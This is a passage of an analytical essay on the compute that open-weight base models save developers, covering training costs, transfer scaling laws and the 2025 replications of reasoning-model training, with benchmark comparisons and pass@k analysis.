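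Kimi K2, whose final training run cost $6.7 million, gives a rough estimate of the saving. If that run was 22.6 per cent of the associated research spending, as at MiniMax, the total was about $30 million. At Z.ai's 12.3 per cent, it was about $54 million. If downloading the model spares a developer the final run and, as a guess, half of the other spending, the saving is $18 million to $31 million, or roughly three to five times the cost of the run alone.

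### What the developer would otherwise have needed

Both of those layers measure what the base cost its maker. The saving to a particular developer is a different quantity:

saving = compute needed to reach the same result without the download − compute added after the download

The first term depends on the result the developer wants and the methods it could use today. It can be well below the compute used to train the base, because methods improve. Moonshot claims that K3's design and training recipe give about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* explains this as reaching the same validation loss (the error on text held back from training) with about 40 per cent of the FLOP. On that measure, a developer with K3's methods could match K2 with 3.0 × 10²⁴ / 2.5 = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so it can't count the other 60 per cent of K2's training compute as a saving. Most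 developers don't quite have those methods, because part of the gain comes from refined data recipes, and Moonshot released the weights and code but not the training data.

Test scores for DeepSeek's models show the same thing. V4-Flash used about a quarter less pretraining compute than V3, yet its base model outscored the base of V3.2, a descendant of V3, on 17 of the 24 tests DeepSeek reports. V3.2's base still scored higher on some coding and maths tests.

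The result a developer wants matters even more. V4-Pro took nearly four times as much compute as V4-Flash, and DeepSeek's scores suggest that most of the benefit went to factual knowledge and long agentic tasks:

| DeepSeek's scores | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA), base model | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| General reasoning (BBH), base model | 86.9 | 87.5 |
| Short factual questions, after post-training | 34.1 | 57.9 |
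| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench), after post-training | 91.6 | 93.5 |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified), after post-training | 79.0 | 80.6 |
| Work in a command line (Terminal-Bench 2.0), after post-training | 56.9 | 67.9 |

Most of the 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to pretrain V4-Pro is unnecessary for a firm that wants to fix software bugs, because starting from V4-Flash would bring it within two points of the same score. A firm that needs broad factual knowledge could much more reasonably count the full amount as saved.

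A base model can also save a developer more compute than was used to train it. Apertus, the Swiss model, took about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain. Alibaba trained Qwen 2.5 32B on 18 trillion tokens, using about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and got much better results in maths and code. The Swiss team would have needed more than 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match Qwen on those tests with its own recipe, so on this definition downloading Qwen would have saved it at least 1.8 times the compute Alibaba used. Part of the gap comes from the Swiss team's decision to train on data that was more open than Alibaba's, and it presumably would not have given up that openness to save compute.

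The definition is a bit artificial for the smallest developers. A university group without a large cluster would not have spent 10²⁴ FLOP anyway. Without open weights, it would have trained a far weaker model or none at all. The gap in ability between that model and the one it can build now measures the benefit better than a FLOP count.

### Effective data transferred

There is a formal version of the counterfactual. In 2021 Danny Hernandez and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, which measures pretraining by the data it replaces. They trained some models from scratch on code in the programming language Python. They pretrained others on ordinary text first and then fine-tuned them on Python. For each fine-tuned model they worked out how much more Python a model of the same size, trained from scratch, would have needed to reach the same loss. They called this extra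 amount the effective data transferred, and found that it followed a simple formula:

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

- D_T is the effective data transferred, in characters of Python.
- D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, also in characters.
- N is the number of parameters, leaving out the embeddings that turn tokens into numbers.
- α measures how quickly the transferred data grows as the developer adds more data of its own. Hernandez and colleagues think it reflects how close the pretraining data is to the new domain.
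- β measures how quickly the transferred data grows with the size of the model, which they take as a sign of how general the model is.
- k is a constant fitted to the experiments.

For pretraining on text, the fitted values are k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38. If a developer fine-tunes a model with 100 million parameters (N) on 10 million characters of Python (D_F), then D_F^α is about 18.2 and N^β is about 1,096, so D_T = 19,000 × 18.2 × 1,096 ≈ 380 million characters. The fine-tuned model does as well as one trained from scratch on 390 million characters, the developer's 10 million plus the 380 million that pretraining supplied.

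The benefit shrinks, relative to the developer's own data, as that data grows:

| Python the developer has | Effective data transferred | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million characters | 250 million | 250 |
| 10 million characters | 380 million | 38 |
| 100 million characters | 570 million | 5.7 |

Pretraining helps more when its data is closer to the developer's task. When half the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, the fitted values were k = 210,000 and α = 0.096, with β unchanged. The developer with 10 million characters then gets the equivalent of about 1.1 billion characters, nearly three times as much as from pretraining on text alone. This gives developers working on code or mathematics a reason to expect more from a base model already trained heavily on their subject.

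A naive conversion of D_T into compute implies that a developer who cares only about Python saves about a twentieth of the base model's pretraining compute by downloading it. At about four characters per token, 380 million characters is 95 million tokens, and training the 100-million-parameter model on them once takes 6 × 10⁸ × 9.5 × 10⁷ = 5.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Pretraining that model at the usual 20 tokens per parameter would take 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

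That calculation assumes the developer could get another 380 million characters of Python. It could, because public code is plentiful, but a publisher of legal commentary can't collect forty times as much of its own commentary. When the extra data doesn't exist, more compute can't replace the base model, so the FLOP figure understates the base model's value. I expect this to be the more common case among firms that build specialised models.

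Hernandez and colleagues fitted the formula to models far smaller than today's and only where the new data was scarce, so their constants can't be relied on for a trillion-parameter model. Developers with abundant data are also outside the range they tested. Cursor, which used more compute to train its base model further than the base's original training had used, is probably one of these developers.

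The compute saved by starting from a checkpoint depends heavily on whether the parent model's training is counted. In 2024 Nvidia researchers cut a 15-billion-parameter model down to 8 billion and 4 billion parameters and retrained the smaller versions. Each needed up to 40 times fewer tokens than training from scratch. When the parent's training was included, the compute saving across the whole family was only 1.8-fold. A developer that downloads the parent gets the larger saving because someone else has already trained it.

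Moonshot did something similar with its own model. For *Kimi K2.5* (2026), it continued pretraining K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, nearly as many as in K2's original run. Reusing K2 saved about half of the combined pretraining compute, assuming a fresh run would have needed all 30.5 trillion tokens.

Published comparisons don't always count the compute used to train the parent model. *KITE* (2026), which describes a way to expand a trained model into a larger one and continue training, does count it. Its expanded model has the same total budget as the models trained from scratch, and that total includes 168 billion tokens from the source model's training. Based on the published compute per token, the source stage accounts for about 30 per cent of the compute, so leaving it out would have made the method appear to need much less compute than it does. The chart in *Limite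 1B* counts only 1 trillion tokens of midtraining for a rival model, MiniCPM5 2B, and marks the earlier pretraining with an arrow. A reader who missed the arrow would put that model's training compute at about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP and conclude that it performed remarkably well for so little compute.

### Compared with a frontier run

Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the training compute of their leading models, so the comparison has to use outside estimates. The most explicit comes from a commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI*, who thinks about 10²⁷ FLOP is reasonable for Claude Mythos and for an OpenAI model codenamed Spud. The commenter reasons that a 300-megawatt site could power about 200,000 H100 chips, which together perform about 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second at 8-bit precision. Three months at 40 per cent utilisation gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At $2 an hour per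 chip, this would cost almost $900 million, which is at least compatible with the hundreds of millions of dollars that the *International AI Safety Report* gives for a leading system.

Against 10²⁷ FLOP, V4-Pro's pretraining comes to about 1 per cent and Kimi K3's to between 1 and 2 per cent.

A second estimate starts from the likely size of Anthropic's models. A commenter under *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* estimates that Claude Opus 4.8 has 650 billion active parameters and Claude Mythos 5 has 1.3 trillion, sizes the commenter says are consistent with gross margins of 80 per cent at Anthropic's prices. After allowing for the experts not used on each token, the commenter judged Opus to be 6 times K3's effective size and Mythos 14 times. The commenter had guessed that K3 has 65 billion active parameters, and using the published figure of 104 billion reduces those ratios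 to about 3.8 and 8.8. When a developer trains for the lowest loss its budget allows, compute grows with the square of model size, because a larger model also needs more tokens. Squaring the ratios puts K3's effective compute at roughly 7 per cent of Opus 4.8's and a little over 1 per cent of Mythos 5's.

The two estimates for Mythos agree fairly well, but they may not be independent, since both assume that the leading developers build models about as large as their hardware allows. Nesov defends that assumption in *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, arguing that cost and speed give developers little reason to keep their biggest models much smaller. But one participant in the first discussion thinks the GPT-5 series has only about 100 billion active parameters. Training such a model on 33 trillion tokens would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and V4-Pro would represent half of that. V4-Pro could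 therefore represent a much larger share of the compute for the ordinary flagship models of 2025 than for the largest models of 2026.

Even if the 1 per cent figure is right, it overstates how far behind open bases are. *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that K3's pretraining quality is about halfway between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, or roughly eight months behind. A base can be that close with so little compute because each further improvement in loss takes a disproportionate amount of compute, and because better methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given quality. Distillation from stronger models may also help. The eight-month estimate is more useful than the 1 per cent figure to a developer choosing a base.

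The compute figures are more useful for working out who needs the subsidy. If a leader can do 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, the time to repeat V4-Pro's final pretraining run depends on the size of the cluster:

| Cluster | Time to pretrain a base like V4-Pro, derived |
|---|---|
| The leader's, as estimated above | 16 hours |
| A tenth of it | 7 days |
| A hundredth of it | 10 weeks |
| 368 B200 chips at 25 per cent utilisation | 18 months |

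The last row shows the most compute Thomson Reuters ever had available, assuming a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each chip. A firm of that size can have a competitive model only if it builds on an open base. A laboratory with a tenth of a leader's compute saves about a week of chip time on the final run, plus the chip time for any experiments it can skip. That helps explain why DeepSeek and Moonshot pretrain their own bases even though they are short of chips compared with OpenAI.

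## What the reasoning-model replications of 2025 showed

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and published its weights and an outline of the training method. By the end of March, universities and smaller companies had built their own reasoning models, most of them on Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models. Some reported costs of a few hundred dollars or less. On competition maths, the best of these models beat o1-preview, a reasoning model OpenAI had released in September 2024. Gains on other tasks were smaller and less consistent, and much of the improvement depended on what Alibaba had already trained into Qwen.

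### R1 and what it cost

OpenAI had kept the training method of its o1 models secret. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described a method that worked about as well. DeepSeek trained its V3 base model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, rewarding only correct answers and the required format, without first showing the model any worked examples. The main test of the resulting model, R1-Zero, was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students with 30 problems a year, all with whole-number answers. Training raised the score on the 2024 problems from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek added rounds of fine-tuning and more reinforcement learning to make R1, which scored 79.8 per cent, compared with 79.2 for OpenAI's o1.

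DeepSeek said turning its V3 base model into R1 took 147,000 H800 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. Excluding earlier experiments on a smaller model, that added about 5 per cent to the roughly 2.7 million chip-hours used to pretrain V3. The ratio was encouraging for anyone who could start from a base model that someone else had paid to train.

DeepSeek's early results were less encouraging. It first tried reinforcement learning on a dense model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and their answers grew longer and more repetitive. The method started to work when DeepSeek moved to base models with 32 billion parameters or more.

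### Learning from a stronger model's reasoning

DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples generated with R1, and used no reinforcement learning on them. Other teams tried this with much less data. All the models in this table have 32 billion parameters. The first starts from Alibaba's base model and the others from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already post-trained.

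| Model | Training examples | Teacher | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 800,000 | R1 | not given | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 26.7 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| s1-32B | 1,000 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 26.7 | 56.7 | 60.0 |
| LIMO | 817 | R1 and others | 16.5 | 57.1 | 79.8 |
| Trained on OpenThoughts-114k | 114,000 | R1 | 16.5 | 50.2 | 79.8 |

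None of the student models matched its teacher, although s1 came within one problem of Gemini. Sky-T1, from a group at Berkeley, appeared shortly before R1 and learned from an earlier Alibaba reasoning model. Its developers said it cost under $450 to train.

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the cheapest fully documented run. Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,000 questions, including past AIME problems, and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning on each. They removed questions that either of two Qwen models could solve, then picked 1,000 from 50 subjects, favouring those with longer reasoning. Only 53.6 per cent of the 1,000 solutions were correct, but they kept the wrong ones because they mainly wanted the model to learn how to reason.

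Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 7 chip-hours, which would cost $14 at $2 an hour. This raised the AIME score from 26.7 to 50.0. The rest of the gain came from making the model reason for longer when it answered questions. When the model produced the marker that ends its reasoning, the software replaced it with the word "Wait", and the model often then corrected a mistake. Training on all 59,000 questions instead of the selected 1,000 gave no substantial further gain, but selecting the 1,000 carelessly lowered scores by around 30 points on average.

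*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model with enough knowledge from pretraining needs only a few good demonstrations to reason well. A model trained on the paper's 817 examples averaged 72.8 over ten tests, compared with 58.3 for the same model trained on the 114,000 examples of OpenThoughts, an open dataset of R1's reasoning.

That comparison has not held up well. *Input-Time Scaling* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B on data from both sources and got the opposite order. In one setting, the model averaged 68.8 over four tests with OpenThoughts data and 61.6 with LIMO data. The gap was widest on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, where it scored 66.7 and 53.5. Careful selection clearly helps, but it is doubtful that 817 examples are as good as a large set.

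Ye and colleagues also selected their 817 problems from a pool of tens of millions, discarding any that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could solve in a few attempts. If that model wrote 1,000 tokens per problem, a single attempt at each of 10 million problems would take 2 × 7×10⁹ × 10¹⁰ = 1.4×10²⁰ FLOP. One training pass over the final examples, at their maximum length of 16,384 tokens, takes about 2.6×10¹⁸ FLOP, so the filtering would use around 50 times as much compute as a training pass.

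### Reinforcement learning on an open base

TinyZero was the cheapest attempt to reproduce the other half of DeepSeek's method, reinforcement learning. Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley used it to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and reported spending less than $30. The model learned to try combinations and check them. This showed that reinforcement learning could work on that budget, but only for one arithmetic game.

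The serious target was DeepSeek's own result. DeepSeek had run reinforcement learning on the Qwen2.5-32B base for more than 10,000 steps and reached 47.0 on AIME 2024. The main attempts to match it, and two smaller projects, look like this:

| Project | Starting model | Training problems | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-32B | 129,000 | not given | 48.1 |
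| DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 | near 0 | 50 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-32B | 8,000 | 4.5 | 27.2 |
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 40,000 | 28.9 | 43.1 |

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, is the most informative about what a newcomer has to work out. Its developers first ran ordinary GRPO on the Qwen base and got only 30. They then made several changes:

- They stopped counting answers that ran past the length limit as plain failures, because sound reasoning can also be long. The score rose to 36, and a penalty that increases gradually near the limit helped again later.
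- They loosened the cap on how much one update can raise a token's probability. With the usual cap of 20 per cent, a token at 0.9 can rise to near certainty, but one at 0.01 can only reach 0.012, so the model soon stops trying unusual steps. DAPO uses 28 per cent for increases.
- They gave every token equal weight. GRPO first averages within each answer, which gives each token in a long answer less influence.
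- They dropped problems on which all 16 attempts were right or all were wrong, since these give no signal, and kept sampling until the batch was full. This made the largest difference, taking the score from 42 to 50.

A team with the right base model and the published algorithm could still end up 17 points behind DeepSeek. ByteDance and Tsinghua released their code and data, which spares later developers much of the work of closing that gap.

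*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took a simpler approach. It used the older PPO algorithm with a plain right-or-wrong reward, and relied on more varied problems. Progress soon levelled off when training used the MATH dataset alone.

Open-Reasoner-Zero is advertised as needing only a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps, but each of its steps used 8,192 answers, compared with 512 in DeepSeek's run. Its roughly 1,200 steps therefore used 9.8 million answers, while DeepSeek's 10,000 used about 5.1 million. DAPO's claim to need half the steps is fairer because its updates also used 512 answers each, although the comparison leaves out the answers it generated and discarded.

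Verma gives a better idea of the cost, describing the published frontier of this kind of training as a 32-billion-parameter base model trained on dozens of chips for two weeks. If "dozens" means 24 to 96, that is 8,000 to 32,000 chip-hours, or $16,000 to $65,000 at $2 per chip-hour. A small company could afford that, but it is a much larger project than TinyZero.

DeepScaleR combined the two approaches. Its Berkeley developers started from a small model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's reasoning, then added reinforcement learning for about 3,800 A100 chip-hours, which cost roughly $4,500. They announced that the 1.5-billion-parameter model surpassed o1-preview, but that depends on which score is used for o1-preview. Muennighoff and colleagues list it at 44.6, slightly above DeepScaleR's 43.1, which was still remarkable for a model of that size. Hu and colleagues used reinforcement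 learning on a Qwen base model of the same size, without distillation, and it scored 3.5.

### The same base trained both ways

DeepSeek compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-32B. The model scored 72.6 on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning on R1's reasoning and 47.0 after reinforcement learning. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the scores were 57.2 and 40.2. The gap was smallest on MATH-500, a set of easier competition problems, where the scores were 94.3 and 91.6.

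Distillation was probably much cheaper as well. Epoch AI puts DeepSeek's 800,000 examples at about 4 billion tokens. Two to three passes over that data with a 32-billion-parameter model would take 1.5 to 2.3×10²¹ FLOP, or $3,500 to $5,200 at the 25 per cent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour used earlier. Creating R1's fine-tuning data took another 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000.

DeepSeek gives no separate price for the reinforcement-learning run on Qwen, but the R1-Zero run allows a rough estimate. That run took 101,000 chip-hours for about 5.3 million answers. At the same rate, the Qwen run would have taken about 97,000 chip-hours and cost about $195,000. The true cost could be well below that if Qwen's answers were shorter.

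Smaller models benefit even more from a teacher:

| Parameters | Fine-tuned on R1's reasoning | Reinforcement learning (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | Reinforcement learning (SimpleRL-Zoo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | 72.6 | 48.1 | 27.2 |
| 14 billion | 69.7 | not given | 14.2 |
| 7 billion | 55.5 | 17.9 | 15.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 3.5 | 4.2 |

These are AIME 2024 scores for models built on Qwen2.5. The comparison slightly favours distillation, because DeepSeek started its two smallest models from Qwen versions specialised in maths. But SimpleRL-Zoo also trained the 7-billion-parameter maths version and reached only 24.0, so the difference in starting models explains a small part of the gap.

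This makes distillation the obvious first choice for a developer short of chips when a stronger model is available to learn from. Performance drops sharply in the smallest models, however. The model with 14 billion parameters is almost as good as the one with 32 billion, but the one with 1.5 billion gets well under half as many problems right. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that advancing the best models, rather than copying them, may still take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

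### What the prices left out

The $14 for s1 covers one fine-tuning run. By the usual formula, Alibaba's pretraining of Qwen2.5-32B, at about 3.5×10²⁴ FLOP, would cost around $7.9 million, or more than 500,000 times as much. Alibaba also paid for the post-training that produced the Instruct version, and Google paid for Gemini. DeepScaleR's $4,500 likewise excludes the cost of Alibaba's pretraining and DeepSeek's teacher model. None of these prices includes the researchers' time or, as far as the quoted figures show, failed runs.

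The low prices measure what the next team must spend once the base and teacher exist, since a developer who downloads Qwen doesn't have to repay Alibaba for training it. They don't support the claim, common in early 2025, that a reasoning model as good as OpenAI's could be built from scratch for tens of dollars. A more useful comparison for a compute-constrained developer is between the $14 run and the reinforcement learning runs that cost tens of thousands of dollars, since both start from free weights and only the first needs a teacher.

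### How much the test scores say

Each of the exam's 30 problems is worth 3.3 points, so Muennighoff and colleagues' improvement from 26.7 to 56.7 means 17 correct answers instead of 8, a large change even on a short exam. Hu and colleagues' lead over DeepSeek is a third of a problem, and DAPO's is about one. Both teams averaged over many attempts, which reduces the luck in the model's answers but can't make up for having so few problems, so their results are better read as ties with DeepSeek than as wins.

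The "before" scores are even less reliable. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 26.7 on AIME 2024 in the s1 comparison and 16.5 in LIMO's, which averaged over 16 attempts. Base models may also lose points on problems they can solve because they don't give the answer in the form the test expects.

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *SimpleRL-Zoo* that Qwen2.5-32B rose from 62.7 to 82.5 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after training on 8,000 maths problems. But Hu and colleagues scored the same base model at 83.3 before any reinforcement learning and 84.9 after it. Most of the apparent gain in *SimpleRL-Zoo* was probably the model learning to answer in the right format, which is useful but takes little training.

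The s1, LIMO and Open-Reasoner-Zero training pools all included past AIME problems, and DAPO rewrote its problems so that the answers were whole numbers, as in AIME. This is ordinary exam preparation, not cheating, but it makes AIME scores a poor guide to general ability.

R1's gains were much larger in math than in software. On the AIME 2024 math competition, it scored 79.8, against 39.2 for DeepSeek's ordinary V3 chat model, which was built on the same base. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug fixing, R1 scored 49.2 and V3 scored 42.0. DeepSeek explains that it had done little reinforcement learning on software because checking the results took too long. Verma later found that a 14-billion-parameter model could not learn to fix bugs across whole repositories even after the training had become stable.

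The AIME 2025 exam was held after Alibaba released Qwen2.5, so it gives a partial check on whether the models had already seen the answers. Open-Reasoner-Zero's score fell from 48.1 on AIME 2024 to 36.0 on AIME 2025, while R1's fell only from 79.8 to 75. Open-Reasoner-Zero's larger drop may come partly from contamination (test problems in the training data) and partly from a harder exam. Even 36.0 is far above what the Qwen base model could do on its own, so memorised answers can't account for most of the improvement.

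### Why Qwen improved so easily

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao, Stella Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards that didn't depend on whether its answers were right. Its MATH-500 score still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards generally did little for Llama models or for the Allen Institute's Olmo.

They attribute this to a useful habit Qwen already had. It often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it, and its answers were more accurate when it did. Random rewards should cancel out on average, but the cap on each update is lopsided, as DAPO's developers had noticed, so training tends to reinforce whatever the model already does often. During training, the share of Qwen's answers containing code rose from 65 per cent to over 90. This effect doesn't improve models whose common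 habits are less helpful.

Contamination is another possible reason. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Mingqi Wu and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest exactly in just over half the cases, while Llama 3.1 8B almost never could. Qwen couldn't do this for problems published after its release either. When they trained on generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, only accurate rewards led to steady improvement. Contamination makes Qwen's MATH-500 gains very weak evidence about any training method, but it casts less doubt on results from later exams.

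DeepSeek ran one of the better controls by applying reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, before o1 appeared and filled the web with long machine-written reasoning. The resulting model scored 22.3 on AIME 2024 and 18.1 on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9 and 4.6 for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. Neither memorised problems nor copied o1-style reasoning can explain the 2025 result. DeepSeek can't rule out such help for R1, since it acknowledges that the pretraining data for V3, R1's base model, contained many answers written by OpenAI models.

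Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, examined whether Qwen gained more than Llama from reinforcement learning because of habits it already had. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model from each family on Countdown, using the same reinforcement learning. Qwen reached about 60 per cent accuracy and Llama about 30. Before training, Qwen was already more likely to check its results and to back up after a dead end. When they fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits before reinforcement learning, it improved as much as Qwen did. The examples worked even when their final answers were wrong, which fits s1's success with a dataset in which almost half the solutions were incorrect.

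Zeng and colleagues tested the idea on ten base models. Qwen2.5-7B and 32B already checked and revised their work, and reinforcement learning hardly changed how often they did so. Mistral-Small-24B, from the French company Mistral, almost never did this before training but did it in about half of its answers afterward. Its average over six maths tests rose from 27.6 to 49.6, more than any Qwen model gained except the 7-billion-parameter maths version. So reinforcement learning can teach a capable base model to check and revise its work even if it rarely did so before.

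Llama 3.1 8B did worse than Qwen2.5-7B. Its average score doubled from 10.6 to 22.0, but its AIME 2024 score stayed at 0.2, while Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 0.3 to 15.6. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Zeng and colleagues trained Llama on only the easiest problems, having found that training fails when problems are too hard for the base model. But needing easier problems is itself a disadvantage of starting from a weaker base.

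Distillation almost removes the gap between base models. After fine-tuning on R1's reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B reached 50.4 on AIME 2024, close to the 55.5 of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had a maths-specialised base. A developer that has to use a less suitable base can therefore catch up by first fine-tuning it on examples from a strong reasoning model. Ordinary examples can make the result worse. When Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on a standard instruction dataset before reinforcement learning, its final average fell from 49.6 to 34.0 as they increased the amount of fine-tuning, apparently because the conventional answers had trained it to stop exploring.

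### The results as they look in late 2026

None of the replicated models is still close to the frontier. By the end of 2025, Olmo 3 scored more than twice as high on AIME 2025 as Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model of the same size. DeepSeek's open V4-Flash scores about 30 points higher than R1 on SWE-bench Verified, and V4-Pro correctly answers nearly twice as many short factual questions as R1. A developer who downloads an open model now starts with a far more capable model than the 2025 teams had after training.

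A school maths exam is also a poor measure of the best models of 2026, which compete on long agentic tasks and professional work. Researchers now use AIME mainly as a low-compute test for small models. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) trained the Qwen3-8B base model with the DAPO method and got average scores of 24.6 on the 2024 exam, 20.5 on the 2025 exam and 17.2 on the 2026 exam. Even with a newer base, the small-scale recipe alone doesn't produce a model near the frontier. Developers with more compute have applied the same idea to much larger models, and *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes reinforcement learning directly on a base with a trillion parameters.

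The result in LIMO that matters most for the pretraining subsidy comes from a side experiment. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Alibaba models with the same architecture on the same 817 examples. Alibaba had trained Qwen2.5 on better data than Qwen1.5, especially in maths and code. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 scored 57.1 on AIME 2024 and Qwen1.5 scored 10.0. Contamination of Qwen2.5's training data with exam questions could explain part of that gap, though in *Input-Time Scaling* a Qwen2.5 model trained on LIMO's data still scored 40 on the 2025 exam. The quality of the base model made a bigger difference than any of the training techniques, so developers who build on open models depend on others continuing to publish better ones.

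*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes s1's success with 1,000 examples as evidence that the reasoning ability was already latent in Qwen's weights. But Zeng and colleagues think that reinforcement learning, at least, improved their models' underlying ability.

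## Whether post-training adds ability or draws out what the base already has

Reinforcement learning can reward only the successes that a model produces itself. If it only makes those successes more frequent, the borrowed base model limits how capable the trained model can become. Ordinary reinforcement learning seems to work mostly this way. But the limit is usually far above what trained models manage on the first try, and fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can raise it.

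### Why researchers count many attempts

A model's usual score, pass@1, is its average chance of solving a problem in one attempt. A higher pass@1 may mean that the model has become more reliable on problems it could sometimes solve already, or that it can solve new ones. To tell these apart, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

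pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has 100 problems of three kinds, and reinforcement learning changes the chance of success like this:

| Problems | Chance per attempt, base | Chance per attempt, trained |
|---|---|---|
| 20 easy | 50% | 95% |
| 40 hard | 10% | 60% |
| 40 out of reach | 0% | 0% |
| **pass@1** | **14%** | **43%** |
| **pass@64** | **60%** | **60%** |

The base model has a 10 per cent chance of solving each hard problem per attempt, so 64 attempts almost always include a success (1 − 0.9^64 = 99.9 per cent). Post-training triples pass@1, but the trained model can't solve any problem that the base model couldn't.

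Suppose training also raises the success rate per attempt on ten of the out-of-reach problems from 0 to 5 per cent. That adds only half a point to pass@1 but almost ten points to pass@64, so new abilities are much easier to detect with a large k than with a single attempt.

The test can't distinguish an impossible problem from a very hard one, since a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt has only a 2.5 per cent chance of solving it within 256 attempts. It also counts lucky guesses as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the correct one within 1,024 attempts about 64 per cent of the time.

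### Base models that overtake their trained versions

The best-known evidence that the base model sets a ceiling on post-training comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares models that the SimpleRL-Zoo project trained from Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5 with their bases, sampling up to 1,024 answers per problem and counting a problem as solved if any answer was correct. On all the maths benchmarks, the trained models solved more problems when given one answer per problem, but the bases passed them when given tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base was about 9 points ahead with 128 answers per problem. With enough answers, the base also overtook DAPO's 32-billion-parameter model, the strongest of the open replications on AIME.

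The lists of solved problems show the same pattern. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a sample of programming problems, where guessing is very unlikely to pass the tests, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not.

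Yue and colleagues also ran their own training, using GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-style problems. These are the scores of Qwen2.5-7B on other problems from the same collection:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps brought most of the improvement in pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. The next 300 raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. At 128 problems per step, the model had gone through the training set about 29 times by the end, so repetition may explain much of the drop in pass@256. Yue and colleagues also compared six algorithms, and three left pass@256 marginally above the base model's score. The evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning fails to widen the set of problems a model can solve is therefore stronger than the evidence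 that it necessarily shrinks that set.

Lucky guesses don't explain much of this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems. The base model had at least one sound solution in five of six cases, and the trained model had one in four of six. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's answers, which suggests that it could have written them, though the researchers checked this on only two problems.

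Distillation gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on R1's reasoning beat its base at every k tested. A developer with access to a stronger teacher is therefore less limited by the base model it downloads. This is consistent with the much higher scores of distilled models in the 2025 replications.

Even for developers without a teacher, the upper limit on first-try success in these experiments was high. After 450 steps, the trained model solved 28 per cent of problems on the first try, while the base could solve 69 per cent in 256 tries. Solving all of those problems on the first try would more than double the trained model's score. Most users see a single answer and can't check 256, so they benefit from a more reliable model even if training adds no new ability in this sense.

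### Longer training and outside help

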